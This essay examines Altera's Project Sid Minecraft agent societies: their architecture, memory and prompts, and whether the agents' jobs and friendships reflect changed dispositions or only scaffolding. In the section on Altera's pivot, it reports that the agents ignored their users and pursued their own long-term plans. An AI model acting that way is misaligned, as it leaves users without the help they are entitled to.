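# Project Sid: what Altera's Minecraft agent societies show about cultural evolution and changed dispositions

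## What Project Sid was and what Altera claimed

Project Sid was a series of simulations that Altera, an American startup, ran in 2024. Altera put groups of roughly ten to a thousand AI characters into the video game Minecraft and left them to play for minutes or hours. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, controlled what each character did and said. The company reported that the characters took up different jobs, paid taxes, voted to change the tax law and spread a parody religion from town to town.

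Human societies do all of these things, and much of the press wrote about Sid as if a small society had grown up inside a game. It is less clear what had changed in the characters themselves. A character that farms all day may have become a farmer by living in a village, or it may be following a sentence in its instructions. Altera published many of those instructions with its results, so outsiders can try to work out which.

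### From a neuroscience lab to Excel

Altera's chief executive, Robert Yang, was an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he built computer models of how different parts of the brain work together. According to Altera's home page, his lab shut on 1 December 2023 so that the company could start. Yang's co-founders were Andrew Ahn, Nico Christie and Shuying Luo, according to OpenAI's *Altera uses GPT‑4o to build a new area of human collaboration*. Yang told the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, in *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (2025), that he had wanted to build "digital humans" since he was 17, meaning machines with emotion, desire and even consciousness as well as intelligence. He argued that people would find it hard to work with very powerful machines that lacked such qualities.

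Altera's first product was a companion that joins a person's Minecraft game. GamesIndustry.biz's *Altera raises $9m in seed round to fund AI software* reported that the bot had made a diamond pickaxe, which takes many steps, with no human help. Altera then turned to groups, reasoning in *What is Project Sid?* that much of what matters about people lies in their relationships, so building digital humans means building societies of them.

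The earlier simulation to surpass was Smallville, a simulated town where Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University placed 25 agents in 2023. *Project Sid*, Altera's technical report (Ahn, Becker, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), puts the largest earlier experiments in a single shared world at 25 to 50 agents. It also mentions simulated social networks with up to 18,000 personas, but describes them as restricted settings. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, the Smallville researchers have since founded Simile, a company that uses simulated people to forecast how populations respond to change. People who rely on such forecasts have a practical reason to care whether the agents' behaviour came from their experience or their instructions.

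Sid became public in September 2024 with a video of the thousand-agent simulation. Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* repeated the claim that this was the first simulation of its size and that the agents had begun to develop an economy, culture, religion and government. The technical report followed on 31 October. Yang also presented the work that year to neuroscientists and AI researchers at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who mobbed him afterwards, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*. *MIT Technology Review* published an article about the project on 27 November, and general technology sites covered it within days, including Tom's Hardware in *AI created a Minecraft AI village with up to 1,000 inhabitants*.

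Altera soon moved from games to business software. By 1 August 2025, when Prosus (2025) announced that it was leading an investment of roughly $30 million in the company, Altera had become Fundamental Research Labs and was selling Shortcut, an agent that works in Excel spreadsheets. Soha's *1.000 AI trong Minecraft tạo ra nền văn minh kỳ lạ*, a Vietnamese news report from January 2026, attributes the change to Sid's failure as a product, which it says happened because the agents ignored their users and pursued their own long-term plans. Yang had already told Mitchell that players could not work out how to treat the agents and that the company was rethinking what to sell. The agents' stubbornness need not have come from their experiences, since Altera had deliberately built them to keep their own goals around others. In November 2026 Fundamental Research Labs described its business as AI for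 professional investors, with a "digital analyst" in addition to the Excel agent.

### How a language model comes to play Minecraft

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set during training. Altera relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and did not retrain it as the agents played, so the model was the same at the end of a simulation as at the start, and only its input text changed.

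That text is the prompt. In Sid it might contain the agent's name, its recent actions, a summary of what its neighbours were doing, and a question about what to do next. An agent is a program that repeatedly assembles a prompt, sends it to the model and carries out the answer in the game. Scaffolding is everything the designers put around the model, including prompts, memory, timed signals and rules. Part of it is the trait text, a few fixed sentences describing who the agent is. Ahn and colleagues print the trait text of an agent named Nona, which begins, "You are laid-back and known for avoiding work or responsibility."

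The model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent's memory consists of notes that the software saves and pastes into later prompts. Yang gave Mitchell the example of an agent meeting a character named Kevin. GPT-4o has no information about Kevin, so the agent builds a small database of who he is and what he likes. Errors can be saved in the same way. Ahn and colleagues imagine a villager that, when asked what it is eating, answers "a bagel" although it has no food. That answer goes into later prompts, and the agent then acts as if it does not need to look for a meal.

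Altera chose Minecraft because it has no fixed goal and can hold many players at once. Players dig up blocks, turn them into tools and buildings, and type messages to one another. The agents got information about the game from a software library, Mineflayer, instead of from the screen. Mineflayer translates the game's internal codes into English, so the model receives the code for a pickaxe in the agent's hand as the word "pickaxe". That word appears many times in the model's training data, so the model can reason about it straight away.

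An ablation is a comparison in which researchers remove part of the agent's software to see what stops working. A run is one complete simulation from start to finish. Researchers need to repeat runs to measure the effect of chance, because a language model's output is normally partly random. Yang told Mitchell that when Altera reran its large simulations from the same starting point, the outcome was "pretty different". He added that researchers could replay a run almost exactly if they used an openly available model, turned off the randomness and started from an identical world.

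### The claims in Altera's terms

Ahn and colleagues define a civilization as an advanced society with a high level of institutional development, marked by specialized roles, organized governance, and advances in areas such as science, art and commerce. Their main claims roughly follow that list. Agents with identical trait text took on different roles, including farmer, miner and guard. Agents obeyed a tax law, and when campaigners among them argued for higher or lower taxes, they voted to amend the law and then paid the new rate. In the largest measured simulation, themes such as ecology and pranks came and went in different towns, and Pastafarianism spread. This is a real parody religion whose god is a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and 20 of the agents had trait text telling them to preach it.

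The authors call these results preliminary. Their boldest wording about the agents themselves is that they "form their own professional identities", which suggests that something about the agents had changed, not just what they were doing.

| Experiment | Agents per run | Length of a run | Runs behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering items alone | 25 | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Friendships | 50 | over 4 hours | unclear |
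| Jobs | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 per type of village |
| Taxes and voting | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 per condition |
| Themes and religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 |

This table does not include the thousand-agent societies that made headlines. Altera ran societies of that size, but they overloaded the game server and some agents occasionally stopped responding, so the authors analysed a single run of 500 agents instead. The experiments with repeats and comparisons were all much smaller.

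In its announcement, Altera predicted that an agent civilization would become self-sustaining and even self-improving once the agents' interactions became good enough. No experiment in the technical report tests this prediction.

### Transmission, evolution and starting from nothing

Altera presents its work on themes and religion under the heading "Cultural Transmission". Cultural transmission is the passing of a word, idea or habit from one agent to another. A single case, such as one villager teaching a neighbour a song, is enough to establish it.

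Cultural evolution is change over time in how common different socially transmitted variants are in a population. It happens through copying, alteration, selection or random drift. Suppose the village has several versions of the song, and after some months almost everyone sings the shortest one. That version may have spread because it was easiest to remember, which would be selection, or mostly by luck, because the loudest singer happened to know it. To show that evolution occurred, a researcher has to track the versions and establish that people learned them from one another. Identifying the kind of evolution also requires finding out why the shortest version spread.

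Ahn and colleagues write of watching ideas "evolve organically", but they measured how often certain keywords appeared in the agents' goals and speech. Those counts could rise through cultural evolution in the loose sense, or because many agents running on the same model arrived at the same popular idea independently. A song can spread through a village without changing anyone's taste in music, so even solid evidence of cultural evolution would not show whether any individual agent had changed.

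Press accounts tended to interpret Altera's claims in the strongest way. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* described an attempt to create a civilization "from scratch" with agents that had total autonomy. TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* mentioned specialized software modules but presented the result as what happens when AI personalities are left mostly on their own. *MIT Technology Review* was a little more careful, writing that the agents had received "just a nudge through text prompting" (quoted in Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters*).

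The technical report rules out the idea of a civilization from scratch. In their section on limitations, Ahn and colleagues write that their agents rest on models trained on existing human knowledge and so cannot simulate the emergence of democratic systems, fiat money or communication systems from nothing. GPT-4o has read about elections, taxes and priests. Yang made much the same point to Mitchell about the agents' obedience to the tax law: the notion that one should follow a law is common sense that comes with the language model. This limitation seems to me to be the most important one in the report, and nothing in

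 the later progress of AI has removed it.

Ahn and colleagues also note that their agents lacked vision and spatial reasoning, which made them poor at finding their way and at building together. In October 2026, Google researchers reported that four agents running on the company's Gemini 4 Argon model had finished Minecraft by killing its final boss, the Ender Dragon, in a little over 27 hours. According to 24 Канал's *ШІ-агенти Google першими у світі отримали унікальне досягнення в Minecraft*, those agents also played through Mineflayer, and nobody assigned them roles. Weak game skills were therefore a limitation of agents in 2024. Ahn and colleagues also concede that their agents had no robust innate drives, such as survival, curiosity or community. That limitation matters more here, because an agent without such drives depends heavily on the goals in its prompt.

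### Three ways to explain what the agents did

A disposition is what someone tends to do across a range of situations. Dispositional change is a shift in that tendency that comes from experience, outlasts its cue and carries over to new situations. For example, a bookkeeper might join an office where everyone checks the figures twice, and at first do the same because her colleagues expect it. If she still does it five years later, in a job where nobody else checks anything, her disposition has changed. If Sid's agents changed in this way, a farmer would still lean towards farming in an unfamiliar village after the software had stopped reminding it of its old goal.

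Scaffolding could explain much of the behavior in Project Sid. The agents may have done different things because the software gave them different text, without any change in their dispositions. "We essentially prompt them to be pro-social," Yang told Mitchell, adding that this takes little more than telling the model that it is a human.

Chance can also produce patterns that look meaningful. Suppose two equally good restaurants open side by side. The first couple picks the left one more or less at random, the next couple prefers the place with people in it, and eventually the left one is full and the right one empty. On another evening, the right one could fill up instead. One town's enthusiasm for ecology and another's for pranks might have begun the same way, and a single run cannot rule that out.

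The explanations can also work together. A chance conversation early in a run may decide which sentence enters an agent's notes, and the software may then feed that sentence back to the model for hours. Whether this would count as a changed disposition depends on how the agent behaves once the sentence is gone, or in situations the sentence does not cover. With the model's weights fixed, any lasting change in a Sid agent must be in the text and other data that the software stores for it.

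## How the agents were built and where a lasting change could be stored

Altera called the software around each agent PIANO, short for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration. It has ten modules, each a small program with one job. According to *Project Sid*, the main ones handle memory, goals, social awareness, talking and carrying out actions in the game. An "action awareness" module compares an action's expected result with its actual result, so an agent can notice, for example, that it never picked up the wood it was about to use.

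Many of these modules are the same language model with different instructions, and they pass plain English to one another. Yang told Mitchell that one module role-plays theory of mind (working out what others think and want), another planning, and another choosing small physical actions. Before language models, Yang said, a theory-of-mind module needed its own data set and training, and might still not have worked with the other modules. Now it needs only a prompt. An agent's "social awareness" in Sid therefore consists largely of guesses about its neighbours, which the software requests from a language model and saves for later.

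### One decision for speech and action

The modules run at the same time but at different speeds. Planning can take a while, and in the meantime a reflex module with a small, fast neural network can respond to danger. The modules store nothing themselves. Each one reads from a shared record called the agent state and writes its results back to it. For example, if the social module classifies Bob as friendly, it records that in the agent state, where the other modules can use it.

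A module called the cognitive controller makes the agent's high-level decisions. A filter passes it only the parts of the agent's state that seem relevant. The controller chooses an intention, which the software broadcasts to the modules that produce speech and action.

*Project Sid* illustrates the need for this with two agents, Abby and Bob. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. If separate calls to the language model control Abby's speech and actions, one might produce the reply "Sure thing!" while the other sends her exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he does not have. In PIANO, the controller would first decide whether Abby should hand over the pickaxe, and her reply and action would both follow from that decision. Altera considered producing speech and action in a single call, but judged that this would not scale to agents that also have to control their gaze, facial expressions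 and limbs.

Altera explained in its announcement that it designed Sid's conversation modules to tie an agent's speech to its intentions in some contexts and to let agents chat about ideas detached from reality in others. What an agent talks about is therefore weak evidence of what it tends to do.

The filter also gives the designers a lot of control. For instance, they can make an agent highly sociable by always letting social information through to the cognitive controller, even if the agent has no experience of friendship. The pro-social prompting that Yang described to Mitchell also goes to this controller, as part of the agent's basic instruction. Yang expected fear of death to be just as adjustable, and said that designers could make agents "just be okay with it".

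Yang described the agents' boredom as a number that rises over time and falls when something interesting happens, as determined by a call to a language model. When the number passes a threshold set by Altera, the controller receives the message "You feel bored." An agent that drops its work and wanders off may therefore be responding to this message rather than showing a curious personality.

### What an agent could do alone

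Altera first tested its agents alone. It placed 25 of them in Minecraft with empty inventories, too far apart to meet, and told them to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes, they had collected an average of 17 different items. Some had fewer than five, and the best had 30 to 40, which *Project Sid* compares to a human player with some experience. Agents without the action awareness module collected fewer.

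In a longer test, 49 agents played for four hours and together collected about 320 different items, roughly a third of all those in the game. They found diamonds within about half an hour. Altera reached this performance only with GPT-4o, not with older models, so much of the agents' competence came from the underlying model.

All 25 agents had the same goal and the same software, and Altera attributes most of the variation in their scores to where they started. Some began above ground in rich countryside and others in caves. Agents with the same dispositions can evidently end up with very different scores after half an hour, so different behavior does not by itself show that their dispositions have changed.

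### Behavior as a draw from a fixed model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its input, and the software draws one. An agent's next action can be written in the same way:

p(action | context)

This is the probability of an action, given the context. In Sid, the context can include the trait text, memories, summaries of other agents, the current goal, the text of the law and an observation of the game. The weights determine how the model turns a context into probabilities, and they stay fixed throughout a run. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) uses a similar formula for agents with written memories, in which memory affects behavior only when the software retrieves it and adds it to the input.

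If two Sid agents receive the same context, they have the same chance of taking each action, whatever their histories. Any difference between their actions comes from random sampling. Experience can have a lasting effect only by changing something that appears in later contexts.

In terms of the formula, an agent's disposition is how likely it is to take each action in different situations while its stored text stays the same. The situations might include a village short of food, a stranger asking for help, or an empty forest. Experience has changed the agent's disposition if it has altered the stored text in a way that shifts those probabilities across many situations, including ones the text does not mention.

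A stored note has no effect until the software retrieves it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant whose identity includes a concern for privacy. If the only text about privacy is in a memory store and the software does not retrieve it, that concern does not affect the assistant's next decision. Likewise, a Sid agent could have a record of a formative event and still act as if the event had never happened.

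*Project Sid* names working, short-term and long-term memory but does not explain how information moves between them. It credits the idea of the cognitive controller to an earlier project by some of the same people, *Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023), whose memory system was probably similar. Agents in that project keep a running summary of recent events that emphasizes anything new or relevant to their goals. The summaries go into a recent-memory store. When that store fills up, the software groups similar entries, has a language model condense each group and moves the results to long-term memory. It also deletes old memories that closely resemble new ones.

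In that earlier design, the researchers wrote each agent's background story into its long-term memory, mixing invented events with experienced ones. Sid has a separate slot for trait text, but the prompts that ask agents for their views and votes on the law introduce that text with the words "You remember that", so the model receives Altera's description of the agent as though it were the agent's own memory.

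The table below lists possible sources of a Sid agent's tendencies, and the last column gives operations a researcher could carry out. In its published experiments, Altera updated the law halfway through a run but did not report resetting the other stores.

| Store | Who writes it | Does it change during a run? | How to reset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | OpenAI | No | No reset needed |
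| Trait text | Altera, or a language model generating characters for Altera | No | Replace it with neutral text |
| Community goal | Altera | No | Replace it with another goal |
| Memories of events and conversations | The agent's software, after Altera adds facts such as village locations | Yes | Restore the starting copy |
| Running summary and working memory | The agent's software | Yes, constantly | Clear them |
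| Summaries of other agents | The social modules | Yes | Clear them |
| Social goal | The language model, every 5 to 10 seconds | Yes | Clear it and stop the rewriting |
| Law text | Altera, then an election manager agent | Once, halfway through | Restore the original law |
| Boredom counter | A timer and a language model | Yes | Set it to zero |
| Observation of the game | Minecraft, through Mineflayer | Yes, constantly | Move the agent to a fresh world |

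Resetting one store may not undo a change if the effects of that change have already spread to another store. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this on an agent with an editable self-description and a memory. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favored quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

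A second language model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style. The rating was 2.0 for an agent that had never had the new description and 7.0 for one with the new description and the memories. After Tallam restored the old description, it fell only to 5.4. About two-thirds of the shift had survived:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This small experiment had only five test tasks, so Tallam ran a larger one on two other models, using a fixed memory of 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tests. The answers again stayed far from the originals after the original description was restored. But the agent had not acquired these memories through experience, and Tallam acknowledges that adding almost any text might have altered the answers. The short entries may also have encouraged short replies. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at first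 and 575 with the original description and the added memory.

If a researcher restores the description and clears the memory, the model receives exactly the same input as at the start, so no trace of the change can remain. The same is true of a Sid agent if the researcher resets every store and returns the agent to an identical world.

### Does a changed memory count?

Some researchers would conclude that a Sid agent cannot really change. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) compare an agent's memory to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps only if the writer looks it up at the right time, while a lesson the writer has absorbed is available everywhere. They argue that an agent with fixed weights can only ever look its lessons up. Its notes may improve its performance, but without them it is as much a novice as it was on its first day.

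They support this with a theorem about combining ideas. Suppose a field has 20 basic concepts, which form 190 pairs, each with a correct answer. If an agent that relies on notes gets half of the unfamiliar pairs right, it must store at least 152 of the 190 answers to reach 90 percent accuracy overall. A model that learns the underlying rule by changing its weights may need far fewer examples, especially as the number of concepts grows.

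Xu and colleagues state that their result depends on the model being bad at working out the rule from its notes. The gap disappears if the model can already reach the target accuracy that way. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about most of what Sid's agents did. GPT-4o's training data included a great deal about farming, taxes and religion, so a short note could be enough for it to act sensibly in a situation the note did not cover.

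Others count the memory as part of the agent. *Memento-Skills* (2026) presents a system that keeps its model fixed and improves by rewriting a library of skills. Rewriting the library changes the system's policy, meaning the way it chooses actions. Similarly, the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thing a person talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory, not as the abstract model.

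Sid provides a good argument for this broader view. Hundreds of agents ran on the same model, so if only the model counted, lazy Nona and a tireless Pastafarian priest would have the same disposition. That would be a strange way to describe two characters who predictably respond differently to almost any request. The diary comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the software pastes a Sid agent's current goal into the prompt whenever the agent reconsiders that goal, so the agent does not have to remember to look it up.

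It is more useful to treat the model and its memory together as the agent, and to require more than a new sentence in a file before saying that its disposition has changed. The broader view can be too permissive, because if any edit to the stored text counts, an agent acquires a new disposition every time it writes down a list of items it needs. The narrow view is little help in studying Sid, since it rules out changed dispositions before anyone looks at what the agents did.

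### Working criteria for a changed disposition

A change in an agent counts as more than the effect of a new instruction only if it comes from experience, lasts after its cue is gone and carries over to new situations. Because written memory can be copied, there is a fourth condition that the change should also appear in another agent when a researcher copies the memory into it.

Requiring experience rules out tendencies that designers wrote in advance. Research on learning in unusual organisms and materials draws a similar distinction. According to *Learning in Plants*, definitions of learning agree that it requires some experience and excludes temporary fluctuations. *ELM-CLAIM*, a set of standards for claims about materials that contain living cells, requires that the behavior be absent before training and excludes changes that an external controller can explain alone. Much of Sid's scaffolding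 is an external controller in this sense. A priest who preaches because preaching is written into its traits does not meet the experience requirement, and neither does an agent that leaves its farm because a boredom counter triggered the move.

A sensible cue is the particular text or signal that calls for the behavior, such as a goal that tells the agent to farm or a signal that taxes are due. To test whether a change outlasts its cue, a researcher can remove that text or signal and leave the rest of the agent's memories alone. If all text counted as the cue, no Sid agent could pass, because the model receives only text. Sports scientists do something similar when they study coaching. *Deliberate Practice and Motor Learning Principles* describes a "guidance effect", in which people perform better while they receive feedback and get worse when it stops, because they have come to depend on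 it and have not learned the skill.

Transfer to new situations is harder to show, because the researcher needs to know what the agent would have done anyway. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) controlled for this by discarding any fact about a user that Claude Opus 5.5 already acted on at least a fifth of the time with nothing in its memory. The researchers then gave the model, with fixed weights and a written memory, conversations that contained the remaining facts. Afterward they set one task similar to the original conversation and another of a different kind. For one fact, an agent that had learned it would split a job into short parts with clear stopping points, while a model without memory produced one long plan.

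Memories can also affect behavior in tasks that seem unrelated to them. In *Shachi* (2025), researchers moved GPT-4o-mini agents from either a simulated social network or a simulated economy into a test of cognitive biases, without clearing their memories. The two histories shifted the biases in different ways. For example, agents from the social network leaned more towards immediate rewards and their own group. The researchers ran the experiment only three times, but these shifts are closer to a changed disposition than a villager's continued farming with a farming goal in the prompt.

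An experiment with the team's earlier agents meets some of these conditions. Kaiya and colleagues simulated students choosing a school club. One of them, Fatima, liked music and did not lean towards the anime club at first. After talking with the others, she chose it in 56 percent of cases, apparently under the influence of her best friend. Her preference came from experience, but the researchers asked about clubs at the end of the simulation, when her memory could still contain the conversations about them. A stronger test would be to remove the notes that mention the anime club and then observe how she chose a film or spent a free afternoon.

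Copying one agent's memory into another helps to locate the change. If a farmer's memories make a newcomer with different trait text lean towards farming in another village, those memories hold at least part of the tendency. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar test. The researchers gave agents either another agent's memory or its persona, which is much like Sid's trait text, and then questioned them outside their world. The memory shifted their answers slightly more than the persona did, by an average of 0.037 on the study's measure (p = 0.022), but neither clearly dominated. For agents like these, examining only the memory or only the trait text would miss much of the explanation.

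A memory transplant also needs to be compared with a transplant of unrelated memories. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents worked on a series of research problems with notes from their own earlier problems, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. For two of the models, unrelated notes improved the final results about as much as relevant ones did, so some of the benefit apparently came from having notes at all. If a Sid agent started farming after receiving a farmer's memories, researchers would therefore need to compare it with one that had received a miner's.

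Copying one agent's memory into another will not transfer habits that nobody has written down. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) gives an example from robot tasks. Notes written by GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the success rate of a weaker model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. But GPT-6 Astra also habitually closed the robot's gripper fully around a lifted object, which it never mentioned in its notes, and low-level habits of this kind did not transfer. In Sid, such habits would come from GPT-4o, so every agent would have them from the start. Two agents might then behave alike after the copy only because they always had, so a researcher would have to test the recipient before the copy as well as after it.

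## Experiments that removed the social modules: friendships and jobs

Altera ran several experiments both with and without the modules that keep track of other agents. These comparisons are the nearest thing in its work to a controlled test of where social behavior comes from. An agent without these modules can still talk and act, but it does not build up profiles of the other agents, which Altera called "social world models". Altera did not report resetting or copying its agents' memories.

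Altera removed the modules before the runs began, so the comparison shows whether agents need profiles to develop friendships or jobs. To test whether a friendship or job had become part of an agent's disposition, Altera would have had to remove the profiles after the friendship or job had developed.

Yang told Mitchell that building an agent's architecture had become fairly straightforward, but that there was "just no measure" for much of what Altera wanted to know about agent societies. Altera therefore made up its own measures. In the friendship and job experiments, most of these are scores or labels that a language model assigns to text written by a language model.

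### A change of mood and a shortage of food

In the simplest experiment, one agent shared a closed room with three characters, Lila, Noah and Ethan, who expressed their feelings about it in chat. Lila's messages were affectionate, then irritable, then affectionate again. A language model rated the feeling in the agent's notes on each character from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). Over four repeats, the ratings followed Lila's changes of mood, but they did not when the agent lacked the social awareness module.

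GPT-4o can tell a warm message from a cross one without help, so the experiment shows only that the module records such judgments as intended. It doesn't show that Lila's bad temper had a lasting effect on the agent. If it had, the agent might have stayed wary after she became friendly again, as a person might. Instead, the agent's opinion followed her mood, which requires only an up-to-date note about her.

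Altera then tested whether such notes affect what an agent does. It gave a chef a limited supply of bread, cooked salmon and chicken to hand out to the hungry. Four hungry characters ranged from fond of the chef to hostile toward him. They could do anything the game allows and could choose whether to talk to him. In six repeats, the chef gave more to some than to others, and *Project Sid* concludes that he favored those he felt valued him most.

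The chart behind that conclusion plots the food each character received against the chef's own feelings about that character, not how he thought the character felt about him. The two probably matched, since a chef tends to dislike people who insult him. To tell whether he fed people because he liked them or because he thought they liked him, Altera would have needed a character whom the chef liked and who disliked him.

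A more ordinary explanation is that a friendly character may have chatted with the chef more, stood closer to him and asked for food more often. Altera reports neither a count of requests nor a version of this experiment without the social modules, so the chef's profiles may have mattered less than who was nearby and asked for food.

Even so, the chef's behavior is the best evidence in these small experiments that an experience changed what an agent did. According to Altera, he had only a general instruction to feed the hungry, and he learned what the four characters were like by dealing with them. Nobody tested whether these experiences changed how he treated anyone else. If an hour of David's abuse had changed the chef's disposition, he might have been stingier with a stranger, even after losing his notes about David.

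### Fifty agents and their reputations

Altera next put 50 agents on randomly generated maps for over four hours, or 12 days of game time. Each agent had its own personality and could choose what to do and whom to do it with. The agents developed a network of likes and dislikes. Most feelings were mutual, though some agents liked others who did not like them back, and fewer agents formed ties to introverts than to extroverts.

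To test whether the agents judged one another correctly, Altera gave each of them two scores. A language model read the agent's trait text and rated its "true" likeability. With the same prompt, the model also rated the notes that other agents had written about it, which gave its perceived likeability. Altera then fitted a straight line through the scores of all agents that had at least five observers:

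With social modules: perceived = 4.33 + 0.373 × "true"

Without social modules: perceived = 4.30 + 0.161 × "true"

If the agents had reproduced the "true" scores exactly, the slope would have been 1. With the modules, an agent whose trait text scored 2 would have a reputation of about 5.1, and one whose text scored 9 would have a reputation of about 7.7, a difference of 2.6 points. Without the modules, the same 7-point gap in trait scores would produce a difference of only 1.1 points in reputation. The modules therefore more than doubled how sharply agents distinguished pleasant agents from unpleasant ones.

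The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two slopes do not overlap (0.269 to 0.476 with the modules, 0.093 to 0.229 without). However, the intervals are calculated as if each agent were an independent data point. Agents in the same world talk to each other, so their reputations are not independent, and *Project Sid* does not make clear how many worlds the data came from.

The correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie to the line, whatever its slope. It was 0.807 with the modules and 0.617 without them. The lower figure is still fairly high, which suggests that ordinary conversation conveys a good deal about personality even when no module keeps profiles.

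Altera repeated the calculation with stricter and looser requirements for the number of observers. The table gives a selection.

| Minimum observers | Agents, with modules | r | Slope | Agents, without modules | r | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.646 | 0.365 | 48 | 0.610 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 39 | 0.701 | 0.370 | 45 | 0.606 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 39 | 0.617 | 0.161 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.870 | 0.378 | 26 | 0.663 | 0.159 |
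| 11 | 18 | 0.907 | 0.368 | 15 | 0.686 | 0.142 |

With the social modules, having more agents take part in a judgment raised r from 0.646 to 0.907 but hardly changed the slope. *Project Sid* says that judgments were more accurate when more agents took part in them. This holds if accuracy is measured by r, but not if it is measured by the slope, as Altera does when it charts how the agents' judgments improved over the four hours.

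The two statistics are related by a simple formula:

r = slope × (spread of "true" scores ÷ spread of perceived scores)

Since the slope stayed the same, the ratio in brackets must have risen, from about 1.8 to about 2.5. Averaging alone could have raised it. A single observer may have met someone on a bad day, but averaging over eleven observers reduces such noise, so the perceived scores vary less. The ratio may also have risen because requiring eleven observers removes 28 of the 46 agents and leaves the best connected, who may have had more extreme personalities. Altera could have separated these effects by recalculating the same 18 agents' reputations from one, five and eleven of their observers, chosen at random. Altera suggests that the agents' collective judgment may have come from gossip or from simple averaging, and nothing in the table requires gossip to explain it.

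Using the same scoring prompt for both texts may also have inflated the agreement between their scores. For example, an agent whose trait text calls it generous may talk about generosity because that text is in its prompt. Another agent then notes that it is generous, and the same word appears in both texts. If the scoring prompt rewards cheerful wording, that would also raise both scores together. Altera could have used human raters for one of the texts, or counted gifts and insults. The comparison still wasn't circular, because other agents wrote their notes after dealing with the agent, so its personality had to come through in what it said and did.

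If anything, a high correlation suggests that the agents stayed the same, because after four hours an agent's reputation still reflected the few sentences Altera had written about it. Averaging over observers also hides one agent's particular attachment to another, which is what experience would be most likely to produce. If Ann likes Bob because he once saved her from a skeleton, and nobody else has a reason to like him, her fondness for him counts as noise in this analysis.

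*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* later looked for such attachments directly by starting the same world of 50 agents ten times, without giving the agents goals. In every world, most agents talked to many others at first, then kept up only a few of these contacts. Some pairs formed in several worlds, more often than the agents' general sociability could explain. Similarity in personality did little to predict which pairs would last, but the emotions and traits that two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact did help predict this. The result was somewhat fragile, because pairs did not re-form more often than sociability would predict with other models and other sets of personas. Sid's friendship network may contain attachments of this kind, but Altera would have had to run the same 50 agents repeatedly to find them.

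### Thirty agents with one personality

For its experiment on jobs, Altera removed personality differences by starting 30 agents in one village with the same trait text, goal and memories of the surroundings. It let them play for 20 minutes and ran three simulations of each type of village. Agents counted as specialized only if they chose and changed their roles themselves, developed those roles through interaction and experience without explicit direction or constraints, and acted accordingly.

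The shared trait text consists of two sentences: "You are independent and prefer to work solo" and "You are expressive and let others know what you are doing." Both would help a group divide its work. An agent that prefers to work alone has a reason not to join the crowd at the farm, and an agent that announces what it is doing makes it easier for others to do something else.

The memories help too. Each agent knew where to find a pasture with sheep and pigs, an oak forest, farmland, the town hall, and a cave containing coal, iron and diamonds. These places nearly amount to a list of jobs: shepherd, woodcutter, farmer and miner. The agents chose who did what, but Altera had partly determined which jobs were available.

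### The prompt behind the jobs

Each agent had a social goal, a one-sentence aim that the language model reconsidered every 5 to 10 seconds. Altera printed the prompt it used for this. After the agent's name, it contains the following, in order:

1. The community goal, such as creating an efficient village.
2. An instruction to find one subgoal that fits the community goal.
3. The trait text.
4. Summaries of what other people are doing.
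5. The agent's current subgoal.
6. A ban on one occupation: "You CANNOT BUILD. Do NOT choose to be a builder."
7. A question about whether to change the subgoal, followed by "Keep the same subgoal unless you don't have one or it's already been accomplished."

The model outputs one sentence addressed to the agent. The agent receives this sentence whenever it forms an intention, and a few seconds later the sentence is added back to the prompt as the current subgoal.

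The ban on building and the instruction to keep an unfinished goal are hard to reconcile with Altera's requirement that roles arise without explicit direction or constraints. The ban is presumably there because the agents were bad at building. The instruction matters more, because Altera presents the persistence of the roles as one of its findings.

*Project Sid* describes an agent whose goal was, five times in a row, to "focus on farming to ensure a stable food supply for the village", with "continue" added in the last three. An agent can never finish ensuring a stable food supply, so if the model follows its instructions, that agent will still be a farmer when the run ends. Another goal Altera mentions, mining oak planks for shelter, could be finished within a few minutes, and the agent could then choose a new goal. How long an agent stays in a job may therefore depend partly on how the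 model happened to word its goal.

The instruction to keep an unfinished goal may not fully explain why agents stayed in their roles. Agents without the social awareness module did not stay in theirs. If their prompt also included the instruction, it was not enough to keep them in a job, and knowing what others were doing must have helped. But Altera does not print the prompt for those agents, so removing the module may have changed more than the summaries of other people. Agents with no information about others may also have set themselves short errands and soon finished them.

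### From goals to job titles

After each simulation, GPT-4o read an agent's social goals in sets of five and inferred a role from each set. Each set covers less than a minute, so the label "farmer" describes only what an agent intended to do during that time. The sets also overlap. If each set starts one goal after the previous one, consecutive sets share four of their five goals, so their labels will tend to match even while an agent is switching jobs. Sets that did not overlap would have been a better measure of how long roles lasted.

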